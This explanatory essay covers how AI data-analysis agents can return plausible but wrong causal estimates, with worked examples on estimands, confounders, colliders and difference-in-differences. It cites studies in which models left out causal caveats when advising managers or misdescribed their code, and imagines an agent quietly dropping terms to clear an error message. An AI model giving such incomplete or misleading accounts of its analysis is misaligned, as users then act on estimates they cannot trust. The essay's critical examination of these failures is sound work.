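# Silent errors when AI agents turn causal reasoning into statistical analysis

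## What lies between a causal question and a number?

An AI agent for data analysis is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until it reports an answer. People ask these agents causal questions in ordinary words, such as whether a discount keeps customers or whether a training scheme raises pay. The agent picks a statistical method, runs it on the data and returns a number, usually with a few sentences of interpretation.

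An AI agent can return a number that looks plausible but is wrong, with no sign that anything failed. *Fail Loudly* (2026), a paper on making such agents easier to audit, calls these cases silent errors. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from office work. A database query runs without an error message but groups the records by the wrong key, or the agent writes that it left out trial accounts when its query counted them. Someone with time and access can catch such mistakes by recomputing the figure. Answers to causal questions are harder to check, because they compare what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and no dataset records the latter.

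Getting from a causal question to a reported number takes several steps. An analyst first chooses the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average effect on everyone who got the treatment. Identification is the argument that the available data determine the estimand under certain assumptions. An estimator is the computation that turns the data into an estimate, and code carries it out. Finally, somebody puts the result into words. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) treats choosing the estimand, identifying it and estimating it as separate tasks, and puts the research question before the estimand and the estimand before any argument about identification. An agent may do all of this in one run, and the user may read only the last paragraph of the output.

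### Three results from one experiment

Suppose a company with 1,000 customers wants to know whether support calls reduce churn, the share of customers who leave. It offers a call to 500 of them, chosen at random; 200 accept and 300 decline. The other 500 get no offer and no call.

| Group | Customers | Left | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a call, took it | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Offered a call, declined | 300 | 80 | 26.7% |
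| Not offered a call | 500 | 120 | 24% |

An agent that has this file and the question "do calls reduce churn?" can compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. In the half that got the offer, 100 of 500 customers (20%) left, compared with 24% in the other half. The offer reduced churn by 4 percentage points. Trial statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

The agent can also estimate the effect of the call itself. If the offer works only through the call, the 300 customers who declined contributed nothing to the 4-point drop, and all of it comes from the 40% who accepted. The effect of the call on those who took it is then −4/0.4 = −10 points.

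Another option is to compare the 200 customers who took a call with the 800 who had no call, regardless of who was offered one. Of those 800, 200 (25%) left, compared with 10% of the takers, so the difference is −15 percentage points.

Each computation takes a line or two of code and runs without error. A manager deciding whether to extend the offer to more customers can use the −4, and one who wants to know how a call affects the customers who accept it can use the −10. The −15 is useful to neither, because customers who accept a call may have differed from the rest before the call. The user did not specify in the question which figure they want.

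*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, asks researchers to prevent this kind of confusion by defining the target without reference to any statistical model. "The change in churn if the company offered every customer a call" is defined this way, whereas the meaning of "the coefficient on the call variable" depends on the regression chosen. Researchers have traditionally defined the target as a regression coefficient, but according to *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023), this has drawbacks even when the regression model is correct.

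### Whose effect?

Analysts usually state a causal target precisely by giving every customer two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is what happens if that customer gets the call, and $Y(0)$ is what happens if not. The effect on one customer is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody sees both outcomes for the same customer, so analysts aim at averages and have to specify whom they cover. The average treatment effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, covers the whole population. The average effect on the treated covers only those who got the treatment. The average effect on compliers, which economists call the local average treatment effect, covers people who take the treatment if the experiment steers them towards it but not otherwise.

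In the support-call experiment, −10 is both the effect on the treated and the effect on compliers, because nobody could get a call without an offer. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, credits this result to Howard Bloom's 1984 work. If some customers in the half not offered a call had phoned in and got one anyway, the two averages could differ, and the division would give only the effect on compliers.

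The same paper splits any raw comparison of treated people ($D=1$) with untreated people ($D=0$) into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid D{=}1] - E[Y \mid D{=}0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D{=}1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid D{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid D{=}0]\big)$$

The left side is the −15. The first term on the right is the effect on the treated, and the bracket is selection bias, which is how far the two groups would have differed with no treatment. An analyst normally cannot compute the bracket, but the random offer makes it possible here. The 500 customers without an offer should contain the same mix as the other half, about 40% who would have accepted and 60% who would have declined. Decliners churn at 26.7%, so they account for 16 points of this group's 24% churn. The other 8 points must come from the would-be takers, so their churn without a call is 20%. The call therefore cut takers' churn from 20% to 10%. The remaining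 −5 points are selection bias, since takers would have churned at 20% without a call and the no-call group churned at 25%.

None of the three figures is the average effect on all 1,000 customers, although "do calls reduce churn?" sounds like a question about that effect. The experiment doesn't show how a call would affect the 60% who decline. Their churn is 26.7% without a call and could in principle be anything from 0 to 100% with one. The average effect on all customers therefore lies between −20 points (if a call would keep every decliner) and +40 points (if it would drive them all away). Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowledge from outside the experiment.

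Professional researchers also get this distinction wrong. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet, 2025) reviewed 309 studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Of these, 299 had estimated the effect on compliers, and 183 of those (61%) worded at least one finding as though it were the average effect on everyone. One person classified all the studies, under rules fixed beforehand, so another reader might find a somewhat different share. The consequences can be large. In the paper's analysis of data on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, enrolment raised the share of compliers who saw a primary care physician by an estimated 19 percentage points. The average effect across all participants could lie anywhere from −29 to +42 points, so the data do not show whether it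 is positive or negative.

### What the data cannot supply

More data would not remove the need for causal assumptions. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) makes the general point that an analyst who knew the full distribution of the observed variables could compute any ordinary statistical target directly, but would generally still need causal assumptions to compute a counterfactual one.

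In *How do causal assumptions work?*, Labrecque (2026) explains the assumptions behind the most common kind of analysis one at a time, using a fictitious prenatal programme. Hospitals that used the programme had 2.3 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, and the others had 2.6. Interpreting the difference of −0.3 as the programme's effect first requires consistency, which means that the hospitals recorded as users ran the programme the question is about, not half of it or a late version. It also requires exchangeability, which means that the two groups of hospitals would have had the same mortality under the same conditions. Randomisation makes exchangeability plausible. Without it, the analyst has to argue that the groups are comparable after adjusting for certain variables.

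The records must also be accurate. If 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group are recorded in the wrong group, the difference shrinks from −0.3 to −0.18, and modest under-recording of deaths shrinks it further to −0.09. Nothing in the output would show that these figures are wrong.

The remaining assumption, positivity, requires every kind of hospital in the data to include both users and non-users. Labrecque imagines that only large specialist hospitals took up the programme, and that it made no difference there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type then returns an effect of zero. This result gives no information about the smaller hospitals, but a reader would take it to apply to them. Unlike exchangeability, positivity is an assumption an analyst can check in the data, by counting users and non-users within each hospital type.

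Exchangeability usually causes the most argument, because it depends on which variables the analyst adjusts for. Causal graphs are a tool for deciding. A graph has a letter for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, build everything from three patterns:

- A confounder affects both treatment and outcome. Loyal customers may be readier to accept a call and also less likely to leave, so loyalty makes calls look better than they are. Adjusting for it removes the distortion.
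- A mediator lies on the path from treatment to outcome. If calls work by making customers more satisfied, then comparing customers with equal satisfaction after the call removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.
- A collider is a common effect of two other variables. It does no harm if left alone, but adjusting for it creates an association between its causes that was not there before.

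Colliders are the least intuitive. In a well-known case from epidemiology, babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but researchers found the reverse among babies with low birth weight. Low birth weight has several causes, including smoking and malnutrition, so a small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for another reason, which may be more dangerous. Adjusting for birth weight therefore compares smokers' babies with unusually sick babies, which makes smoking look protective when it probably isn't.

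According to Cinelli and colleagues, the aim of adjustment is to block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome while leaving the causal paths alone. A popular shortcut is to adjust for whatever came before the treatment and nothing that came after. This works in most cases, since post-treatment variables (those the treatment may have changed) include the mediators and many of the colliders. But they show that a pre-treatment variable can be a collider of two unmeasured causes, and that adjusting for some post-treatment variables does no harm. The right choice depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal diagram, which a spreadsheet doesn't record. For example, a column headed "satisfaction" may hold a survey from before or after the call, and the regression will run in either case.

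### Five designs

Researchers have a handful of standard ways to find a fair comparison, called research designs. Each design consists of a source of comparison and the variables and assumptions that go with it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a test that grades a model's choice of design separately from its arithmetic, covers five of these designs.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. The design needs little else if people follow their assignment. When some do not, as with the 300 customers who declined, the difference still estimates the effect of the offer, but estimating the effect of the treatment requires a further argument.

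When treatment was not randomised, analysts usually adjust for covariates. They use regression, matching or weighting to compare treated and untreated people who are alike on a set of measured variables $X$, and assume that among such people treatment is independent of the potential outcomes: $(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp D \mid X$. A single important unmeasured confounder violates this assumption.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the company starts calls in its northern region only. Churn falls from 25% to 19% in the north and from 22% to 20% in the south. The estimate is the northern change minus the southern one, −6 − (−2) = −4 points. Permanent differences between the regions do not bias this estimate. The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the calls, churn in the north would have changed by the same amount as in the south. If it holds,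 the design identifies the effect on the treated, here the northern customers. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its type. Most users check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the treatment began, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that trends can be parallel beforehand and diverge afterwards. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) describes parallel earlier trends as neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption.

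An instrumental variable shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. The random offer is one, and the −10 is an instrumental-variable estimate: the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment,

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z{=}1] - E[Y \mid Z{=}0]}{E[D \mid Z{=}1] - E[D \mid Z{=}0]}$$

where $Z$ marks who got the offer. The instrument has to move the treatment at all, and it has to be as good as random. It must have no other route to the outcome, which economists call the exclusion restriction. And it must not push some people towards the treatment while pushing others away. With all that in place, the ratio gives the effect on compliers.

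Angrist and Krueger's study of schooling, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses as its running example, depends on the exclusion restriction, here the assumption that birth date affects earnings only through schooling. American pupils could leave school at a certain age, so those born early in the year could drop out with less schooling. Men born in the last quarter of the year had 0.15 years more education than men born in the first and earned 1.4% more. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives roughly 9% per extra year of school. The Academy notes that birth date also changes the age at which a child starts school. If starting age affects earnings by itself, the 9% is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the division. Even a valid estimate would apply only to those whose schooling depended on their birth date, mostly pupils likely to drop out as soon as the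 law allowed.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. For example, hospitals typically give newborns under 1,500 grams extra medical care. Babies just below and just above that weight should be nearly alike in everything else, so a jump in survival there suggests that the care made the difference. Almond and colleagues, whose study the Academy describes, found lower one-year mortality just below 1,500 grams, although lighter babies die more often in general. The effect is the gap at the cutoff $c$ between the average outcome approached from above and from below, with the sign depending on which side gets the treatment. This assumes that nothing else that affects the outcome jumps at the cutoff, and the estimate applies to cases near it. If crossing the cutoff only makes treatment more likely, the analyst divides the gap in outcomes by the jump in the probability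 of treatment, as with an instrument.

### Loud and silent failures

Suppose an agent analysing the support-call data misspells a column name. The program stops and prints an error message, which the agent can read before it tries again. This loud failure takes time to fix, but nobody mistakes it for a result. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, a benchmark that runs models' code and checks the estimate, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the failure they consider dangerous, in which the method sounds sensible and the code runs, but the agent confidently reports an estimate of the wrong causal quantity.

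A wrong estimand can go unnoticed because the arithmetic is right. The agent computes that calls reduce churn by 10 points among customers who take them, but writes only that calls reduce churn by 10 points. A manager then budgets for calls to all 1,000 customers and expects 100 fewer departures, which the experiment does not support.

A false assumption can cause a silent error because the estimator doesn't test it. Suppose the message with the offer reassures people and lowers churn by one point among everyone who receives it, whether or not they take the call. Calls then account for only 3 of the 4 points, and the true effect on people who take the call is −3/0.4 = −7.5. The code still divides −4 by 0.4 and returns −10, and no column in the file records the message's own effect.

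An agent's unreported choices can change the estimate without the user noticing, even when the estimand is right and the assumptions hold. For example, the agent has to decide whether a customer who pauses a subscription has left, and whether to count departures over 30 days or 90. If it chooses 30 days, estimates an effect of −10 and doesn't report the choice, the user has no reason to ask about 90 days, even if that would have given −6.

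## Why can a wrong causal analysis run without any warning?

When an agent runs a regression, the software computes a coefficient, a standard error, a p-value and usually some measure of fit from the columns in the file. It can do this arithmetic even when a causal assumption is false, so it shows no error message. Often the output would be exactly the same if the assumption were true.

### One table, two effects

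Suppose 100 people took a job-training course and 100 did not. The file records who had a job a year later, and a column headed "licence" records who could drive.

| | Took the course | Of these, had a job | No course | Of these, had a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| No licence | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The course group's employment rate was 24 percentage points higher. But 60% of licence holders and 20% of people without a licence had a job whether or not they took the course, so the difference after adjusting for licences is 0. An agent can compute either number with a line of code. The unadjusted difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 37 points, which most readers would take as good evidence of an effect.

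Which number is right depends on how people got their licences. If they all had them before the course, and drivers were more likely to enrol because it was out of town, then the licence is a confounder, and the course had no effect as long as the groups differed in no other relevant way. If instead the organisers drew names at random and the course included driving lessons, then the course raised the share of licence holders from 20% to 80%, a licence raised the chance of a job by 40 points, and the total effect of the course is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. Adjusting for licences would then remove the whole effect, because the course worked only by helping people get licences.

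An intermediate case is also possible. If 50 of the participants could drive beforehand and the course taught another 30, then 40% of the group would have found jobs without the course, and its effect on them is 12 points. The table is identical in every case.

The reason is a rule of probability. Write $x$ for the course, $z$ for the licence and $y$ for the job. Any table of these three variables satisfies

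$$P(x,z,y) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x,z) = P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z)$$

The middle expression follows the confounder story, in which licences come first and influence enrolment. The right-hand expression follows the mediator story, in which enrolment comes first. Here, half of the 200 people hold a licence, and 80% of those took the course. Half of the 200 also took the course, and 80% of those hold a licence. Both calculations give the same 80 people. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) describes the two causal graphs as observationally equivalent, meaning that each can produce any distribution the other can.

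More data would only narrow the intervals around both numbers. With 20,000 people in the same proportions, the interval around 24 would run from about 22.7 to 25.3. Measures of fit would not help either. In both stories, adding the licence column improves the regression's predictions because licence holders have more jobs. An agent that picks control variables by fit would therefore adjust for the licence every time and report 0, even when the correct answer is 24. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, warned against leaving this choice to statistical criteria.

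Simpson's paradox, in which an overall association reverses within every subgroup, is a more dramatic form of this problem that statisticians have known about for decades. Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, give a textbook example in which a drug seems to lower survival overall but raises it among both men and women. The results split by gender are right, since gender is a potential confounder. If the same column instead records blood pressure after treatment, which the drug can change, the overall results are right and the drug is harmful. Pearce and Lawlor conclude that no statistical method can identify which situation applies. Pearl traces the demonstration to a 1981 paper by Lindley and Novick, and adds a graph in which adjusting for one variable after another can flip the sign of the estimate at every step.

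*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) makes the same point with four teaching datasets. A different process generated each dataset, but in all four, regressing the outcome on the exposure gives a slope of 1, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a third variable, Z.

| Role of Z | Slope without adjusting for Z | Slope after adjusting | Correct effect |
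|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 apart from Z |
| Collider of two unmeasured causes | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The datasets also show that a little extra information can help a lot. A second version includes measurements of Z from both before and after the exposure, and adjusting only for the earlier one gives the right total effect in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, it still gives a wrong estimate of 0.88. That dataset contains the pre-treatment collider that Cinelli and colleagues warn about, though several methodologists consider this pattern rare in its pure form. In the training example, the date on each licence would answer most of the question. An agent could ask for those dates, but no statistic in the original file would indicate that it needs them.

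*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves the general point behind these examples, that the distribution of the observed variables never determines the effects of all possible interventions unless the analyst adds assumptions. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026), a paper on agents that write causal analyses, therefore requires a valid analysis to give accurate estimates when its assumptions hold, to state those assumptions, and to assess those for which the data provide evidence. Developers can test accuracy on simulated data, where they know the true effect, but this doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular company's records. Evidence for that has to come from outside the records.

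### A difference-in-differences with the wrong sign

Some false assumptions can be detected in the data, but only if the analyst knows which check to run. A common case is difference-in-differences with staggered adoption, where units start treatment at different times.

Suppose region A starts the training course in period 2 and region B starts it in period 3. The outcome is the employment rate, measured in points above its starting level. Without the course, it would have stayed at 0 in both regions, so parallel trends hold exactly and any outcome in a period with the course is the course's true effect. In region A, the effect grows from 1 in period 2 to 4 in period 3. In region B, it is 1 in period 3. The average of these three effects is 2.

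The traditional regression for such data, two-way fixed effects, gives each region and each period its own intercept and the treatment a single coefficient $\beta$:

$$Y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \beta D_{gt} + u_{gt}$$

where $D_{gt}$ is 1 if region $g$ has the course in period $t$ and 0 if not. To find $\beta$ by hand, first remove from $D$ whatever the region and period averages explain. What remains is the residual, $e = D - (\text{region average}) - (\text{period average}) + (\text{overall average})$. Region A has the course in two of three periods, everyone has it in period 3, and the overall average is one half, so for A in period 3 the residual is $1 - 2/3 - 1 + 1/2 = -1/6$.

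| Region and period | Outcome $Y$ | Course $D$ | Residual $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| A, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, 3 | 4 | 1 | −1/6 |
| B, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| B, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The coefficient is the sum of $e \times Y$ divided by the sum of $e^2$:

$$\beta = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{-1/6}{1/3} = -0.5$$

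According to the regression, the course lowers employment by half a point. In fact it raised employment wherever and whenever it ran.

The example comes from *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018), which proves that under parallel trends the coefficient is a weighted sum of the true effects. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. In the example, the weights are 1 on A's effect in period 2, 1/2 on B's effect in period 3, and −1/2 on A's effect in period 3, so a larger effect for A in period 3 lowers the estimate.

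The negative weight arises because the regression averages two comparisons. The first compares A's change from period 1 to 2 with B's, while B still has no course, and gives 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. The second compares B's change from period 2 to 3 with A's and gives 1 − 3 = −2. Region A already has the course in both periods, so its 3-point rise is a growing treatment effect, but the regression subtracts it as if it were the ordinary trend. The average of 1 and −2 is −0.5. If the effect had been 1 throughout, A would not have changed between periods 2 and 3, and the coefficient would have been 1. The false assumption that the effect is constant appears nowhere in the regression output. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths as its illustration, describes the opposite error, a positive coefficient when every true effect is negative.

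Experts used two-way fixed effects regressions for years. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found them in 20% of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012, although fewer than a tenth of those had staggered adoption. When they ran the regression on data from one well-known study, 40% of the weights were negative.

Unlike with the licence problem, an analyst can compute a warning for this one. The weights depend only on who got the treatment and when. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also propose dividing the size of the coefficient by the standard deviation of the weights. The result is the smallest standard deviation of the effects that could make the true average and the coefficient differ in sign. For the two regions it is about 0.27 points, while the true effects (1, 4 and 1) have a standard deviation of 1.4. Free software does this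 calculation, but an ordinary regression command doesn't.

Several newer estimators avoid the bad comparison:

- Callaway and Sant'Anna's, from *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), estimates a separate effect for each starting group and period and then averages them. Its comparison units are ones without the treatment at that point.
- Sun and Abraham's also estimates effects separately by starting date and time since the start, and then combines them.
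- The imputation estimator of Borusyak and colleagues predicts what treated units would have done without treatment. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of software projects that took up AI tools in different months, uses it as its main method because it never takes already-treated projects as controls.
- De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's own estimator compares units whose treatment changes between two consecutive periods with units whose treatment stays the same.

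These estimators still need parallel trends and an untreated group for comparison. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that there may be no such group for estimating the effects of later periods. In the example, everyone has the course in period 3, so the newer methods can recover only A's first effect of 1. They give no estimate for the other two effects, while the old regression returns a number for the whole period because it assumes that the missing effects equal the rest.

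Not everyone thinks that negative weights disqualify an estimate. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey, objects to calling comparisons with treated units "forbidden", because parallel trends is often an approximation too and researchers have to trade one assumption against another. This is a fair defence of an analyst who has looked at the weights and expects effects to vary little, but it does not help a user who asked for a difference-in-differences and received −0.5 without being told about the weights or the assumption that effects vary little.

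### Method-data mismatch and confidence laundering

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls this kind of error a method-data mismatch. An analyst applies a method to data that don't meet its requirements and gets a number that is arithmetically correct but doesn't answer the causal question. She uses "vibe econometrics" to mean causal analysis done by prompting an AI, where a user can name a method faster than anyone can check whether it fits the data.

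In one of her cases, a health insurer's analysts want to know whether a care-management programme cut costs. Their vendor has already summed the claims into one total per member per month. The analysts ask an AI assistant for a difference-in-differences analysis and get a statistically significant saving with a narrow confidence interval. But the comparison group comes from another insurance product, with different rules for processing claims, and the data cover only two periods before the programme.

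Monthly totals are fine here because the question is about total cost, but they could mislead if the vendor added up the two groups' claims differently. If, for example, it began leaving disputed claims out of the programme group's totals when the programme started, costs would appear to fall even if the programme did nothing, and the monthly totals alone would not show why. Ashton also says that two earlier periods make parallel trends untestable, which is slightly too strong. Two periods allow one comparison of the groups' earlier changes, though that is weak evidence.

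Ashton's other main case concerns a reading programme that 30 school districts adopted in 2023. An AI assistant runs an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a jump or a change of slope in an outcome after a given date, and reports a significant improvement. The jump comes from a new reading test, with a different scale and pass mark, that the state introduced the same year. The school board couldn't tell this from the report alone. Ashton writes that the board has no way of knowing, but a member might well remember the new test. Districts without the programme would presumably show the same jump, so an analyst who compared the two groups would probably catch the error. The assistant in her example analysed a single series, as the user asked.

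Diagnostics can also pass for the wrong reason. In a third case, a newly merged company matches employees on job title and other variables to check whether it pays demographic groups equally. The matched groups look well balanced, but a "Senior Analyst" at one of the old companies did the same work as a "Manager" at the other. The balance statistics compare job titles, so they can't show that employees with the same title did different work.

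Ashton's term for what happens next is confidence laundering. Weak evidence comes to look rigorous because readers trust the format in which it arrives. She contrasts a table of average costs before and after a programme, which a board would recognise as descriptive, with an AI-written report on the same data that includes a coefficient, p-values, a chart of subgroup effects and a paragraph of interpretation. The report is more convincing but no more valid. It may even include robustness checks on the wrong point, for instance that the result survives a change from a linear to a logistic model when nobody has plotted the earlier trends. The 24 points in the licence example would pass that check easily. Unlike p-hacking, none of this requires the analyst to do anything knowingly wrong. (Her third failure, "invisible forking", concerns repeated reruns that leave no record, and her proposed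 remedy is a written commitment before the analysis, the Analysis Contract.)

### Are these errors more common or harder to see than before?

Ashton concedes that the errors are old but argues that AI changes their "frequency and invisibility". On frequency, she reasons that a mismatch used to require someone who could program a method but not check it, whereas now anyone who can write a prompt can make the mistake. This is plausible, but her paper is conceptual and measures neither. Its cases are composites, and nobody has tested the framework in the field. Her most direct experimental evidence is a trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. That trial concerns programming speed, not the validity of estimates. She plans a companion study that would give models datasets with known flaws and check whether their reports differ from reports on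 sound data.

More people could also make these mistakes before AI than she suggests. They included researchers who used two-way fixed effects in leading economics journals, and most of the researchers in Locher and colleagues' review, who estimated an effect on compliers but described it as the effect on everyone. To show that AI has raised the error rate, someone would have to compare similar questions answered with and without it. The total number of wrong estimates could rise even if the rate fell, because far more people can now run an analysis.

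More evidence on visibility comes from related tasks. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six correlations about companies' use of AI, such as a 40% fall in report-writing time after adoption. The models named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, in 92–100% of replies when the prompt asked for an academic examination, but in only 7–18% when it asked for management advice. Adding a one-sentence request to reconsider from a causal perspective raised the rate to 73–100%, so the models were able to give the caveat but mostly left it out when advising managers. The models ran no analysis, and the study didn't compare them with human consultants, who might leave out the same caveats. Still, the result fits Ashton's account, because the models usually omitted the warning when advising managers, the people who most need it.

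Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, report signs of improvement. They asked 11 models to write code that predicts what would happen to people without an intervention, using records in which some people had received it. This is prediction, not effect estimation, but it relies on a similar assumption, that treated and untreated people with the same recorded features are comparable. When the prompt described the setting, 8.1% of replies from the older models either wrongly claimed to predict the intended outcome or misdescribed the code. The figure was 0.15% for the newer models, those released by September 2026. When the prompt did not describe the setting, the newer models often wrote unsuitable code but warned about it. In child welfare, 86 of their 150 replies mentioned the problem without fixing it, and 63 of those 86 stated outright that the code did not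 predict outcomes without intervention.

Warnings about assumptions remained rare even when the code was right. Zhang and Coston also tried a prompt that spelled out the correct procedure, and nearly every model followed it. Among the correct replies, just 2.4% from older models and 21.1% from newer ones named an assumption that the procedure needs. Even a user who specifies the right method will therefore usually get working code from a newer model with no reminder of what must be true for the result to be valid.

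## What can be lost when everyday causal reasoning is made formal?

Before an agent runs a regression, it has to turn the user's words into variables, a causal graph and an estimand. Suppose the organiser of the job-training course writes, "Most people on the course can drive, so bear that in mind." The remark could mean that drivers were more likely to enrol, in which case the effect is 0, or that the course taught people to drive, in which case the effect is 24 points.

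The agent can go wrong here by misreading the organiser. It can also understand the organiser correctly and still go wrong, because the organiser is mistaken about the course. A translation is faithful if it matches what the user meant, and valid if the assumptions in it are true. Suppose the organiser says clearly that drivers were more likely to enrol:

| | Drivers were more likely to enrol | The course taught people to drive |
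|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the organiser and adjusts for licences | 0, correct | 0, but the effect is 24 |
| Agent overrules the organiser and does not adjust | 24, but the effect is 0 | 24, correct |

If developers train an agent to follow users closely, it will make more errors of the kind in the top right cell and fewer of the kind in the bottom left. Training it to correct users will do the opposite. Errors in the bottom left may be harder to catch, because the organiser will assume that the analysis reflects what they said. Avoiding both kinds requires a fact from outside the conversation, such as the dates on the licences.

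### From ideas to columns

People were already losing meaning when they formalized their causal reasoning before they had AI agents. In *Hypothesis Formalization*, Jun, Birchfield and colleagues (2021) watched 24 data workers, most of them freelancers, turn their own hypotheses into statistical models. The workers were asked which aspects of a person's background are associated with income after high school. They first brainstormed hypotheses as if they could have any data they liked. They then saw a list of variables, described how they thought income came about, and specified a model. Eighteen of them later ran their analyses at home and explained them in an interview. Because the question concerned association, the study shows how people turn ideas into models, not how well they estimate effects.

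Participants often redefined their ideas to fit the data. One started with "privilege" and ended up with parental income. Another expected people interested in science and technology to earn more, and had thought of measuring interest by attendance at school clubs, but switched to college major after seeing the variables. Some people study engineering for the salary, so a result about majors may not hold for interest. An agent that reads a list of column names can make the same substitution and may still write "interest" in its final paragraph.

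Familiar methods had a similar influence. The dataset recorded income in bands, which didn't suit the linear regression one research psychologist had planned, so the psychologist generated artificial, normally distributed incomes and used those instead. Three participants refused to write down a causal model because they feared it would bias the analysis. One of them also thought some relationships, such as the effect of age on income, were too obvious to record. This person expected income to level off with age, while another participant assumed it kept rising.

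Jun and colleagues also describe a hypothetical census researcher who wants to know how sex and race interact to affect income. The software warns that the model has not converged, meaning that the fitting procedure has not settled on an answer. The researcher removes the interaction terms and the warning disappears, but the model can no longer show how sex and race interact. An agent that repairs its own code after an error could easily do the same, leaving no warning that the original question had gone unanswered.

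### Tools that make analysts state the graph

The 20 statistical tools in that study offered analysts little help with choosing a model that tests their idea. *Tisane* (Jun, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that starts from the idea. The analyst declares the variables and states which ones cause others and which are merely associated. Tisane turns these statements into a graph and suggests controlling for causes of the treatment, other causes of the outcome, and variables associated with both. It never adds these controls by itself, because the right choice also depends on knowledge such as the order of events. A mediator is also a cause of the outcome, so an analyst who accepted every suggestion could adjust for one, such as a licence that people earned on the course.

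Three researchers tried Tisane on their own work. One, who was studying four versions of an app, was not comfortable calling anything a cause and entered associations instead. Tisane still helped this researcher notice that an earlier model used the wrong distribution for the outcome and change the analysis before submitting the paper.

The software tool *rTisane* (Jun, Misback and colleagues, 2024) lets analysts write that two variables are related without saying which affects the other, but they have to choose a direction for every such link before it produces a model. It then selects control variables by the rules of Cinelli and colleagues. This guarantees that the model matches the graph, but an analyst who was unsure of a link's direction has had to pick one, and the regression formula doesn't show that doubt.

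Jun and colleagues tested rTisane with 13 analysts, who modelled influences on income in US census data with and without the tool. Two stopped partway, and three others produced a model only when they used rTisane. Without it, five analysts changed the question they were trying to answer as they worked. *rTisane* (Jun, Misback and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, calls this "risky conceptual drift". It also suggests that a formal language may serve analysts better than free text, although the study compared the tool with a guided exercise and did not involve a chatbot.

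One case from this test shows how a tool can preserve the user's meaning but make the result less accurate. A graduate student wanted to know how employment status affects income. In his graph, education, age, race and sex affect employment, and only employment directly affects income. Without rTisane, he built a regression with all five variables and several interactions. With rTisane, he got a regression of income on employment alone. Jun and colleagues point out that his graph requires no adjustment for the other variables, and say that his own model departed from the graph to get a better fit.

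They are right about fidelity, but the graph is hard to believe. It implies that among people who work for a wage, those with five years of college earn no more than those who stopped after grade 12. The data also count against it. The student's own model scored 60,327,741 on the Akaike information criterion, and the rTisane model scored 60,781,341. The criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra terms, and lower is better. If his graph were correct, the extra variables in his own model should not have improved the score. The improvement is good evidence that some arrows are missing, although fit can't establish which way an arrow points, as the licence example showed. His own regression at least adjusted for the likely confounders. The developers say that rTisane is not designed to prevent errors that come from limited knowledge of the subject.

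### When a language model draws the arrows

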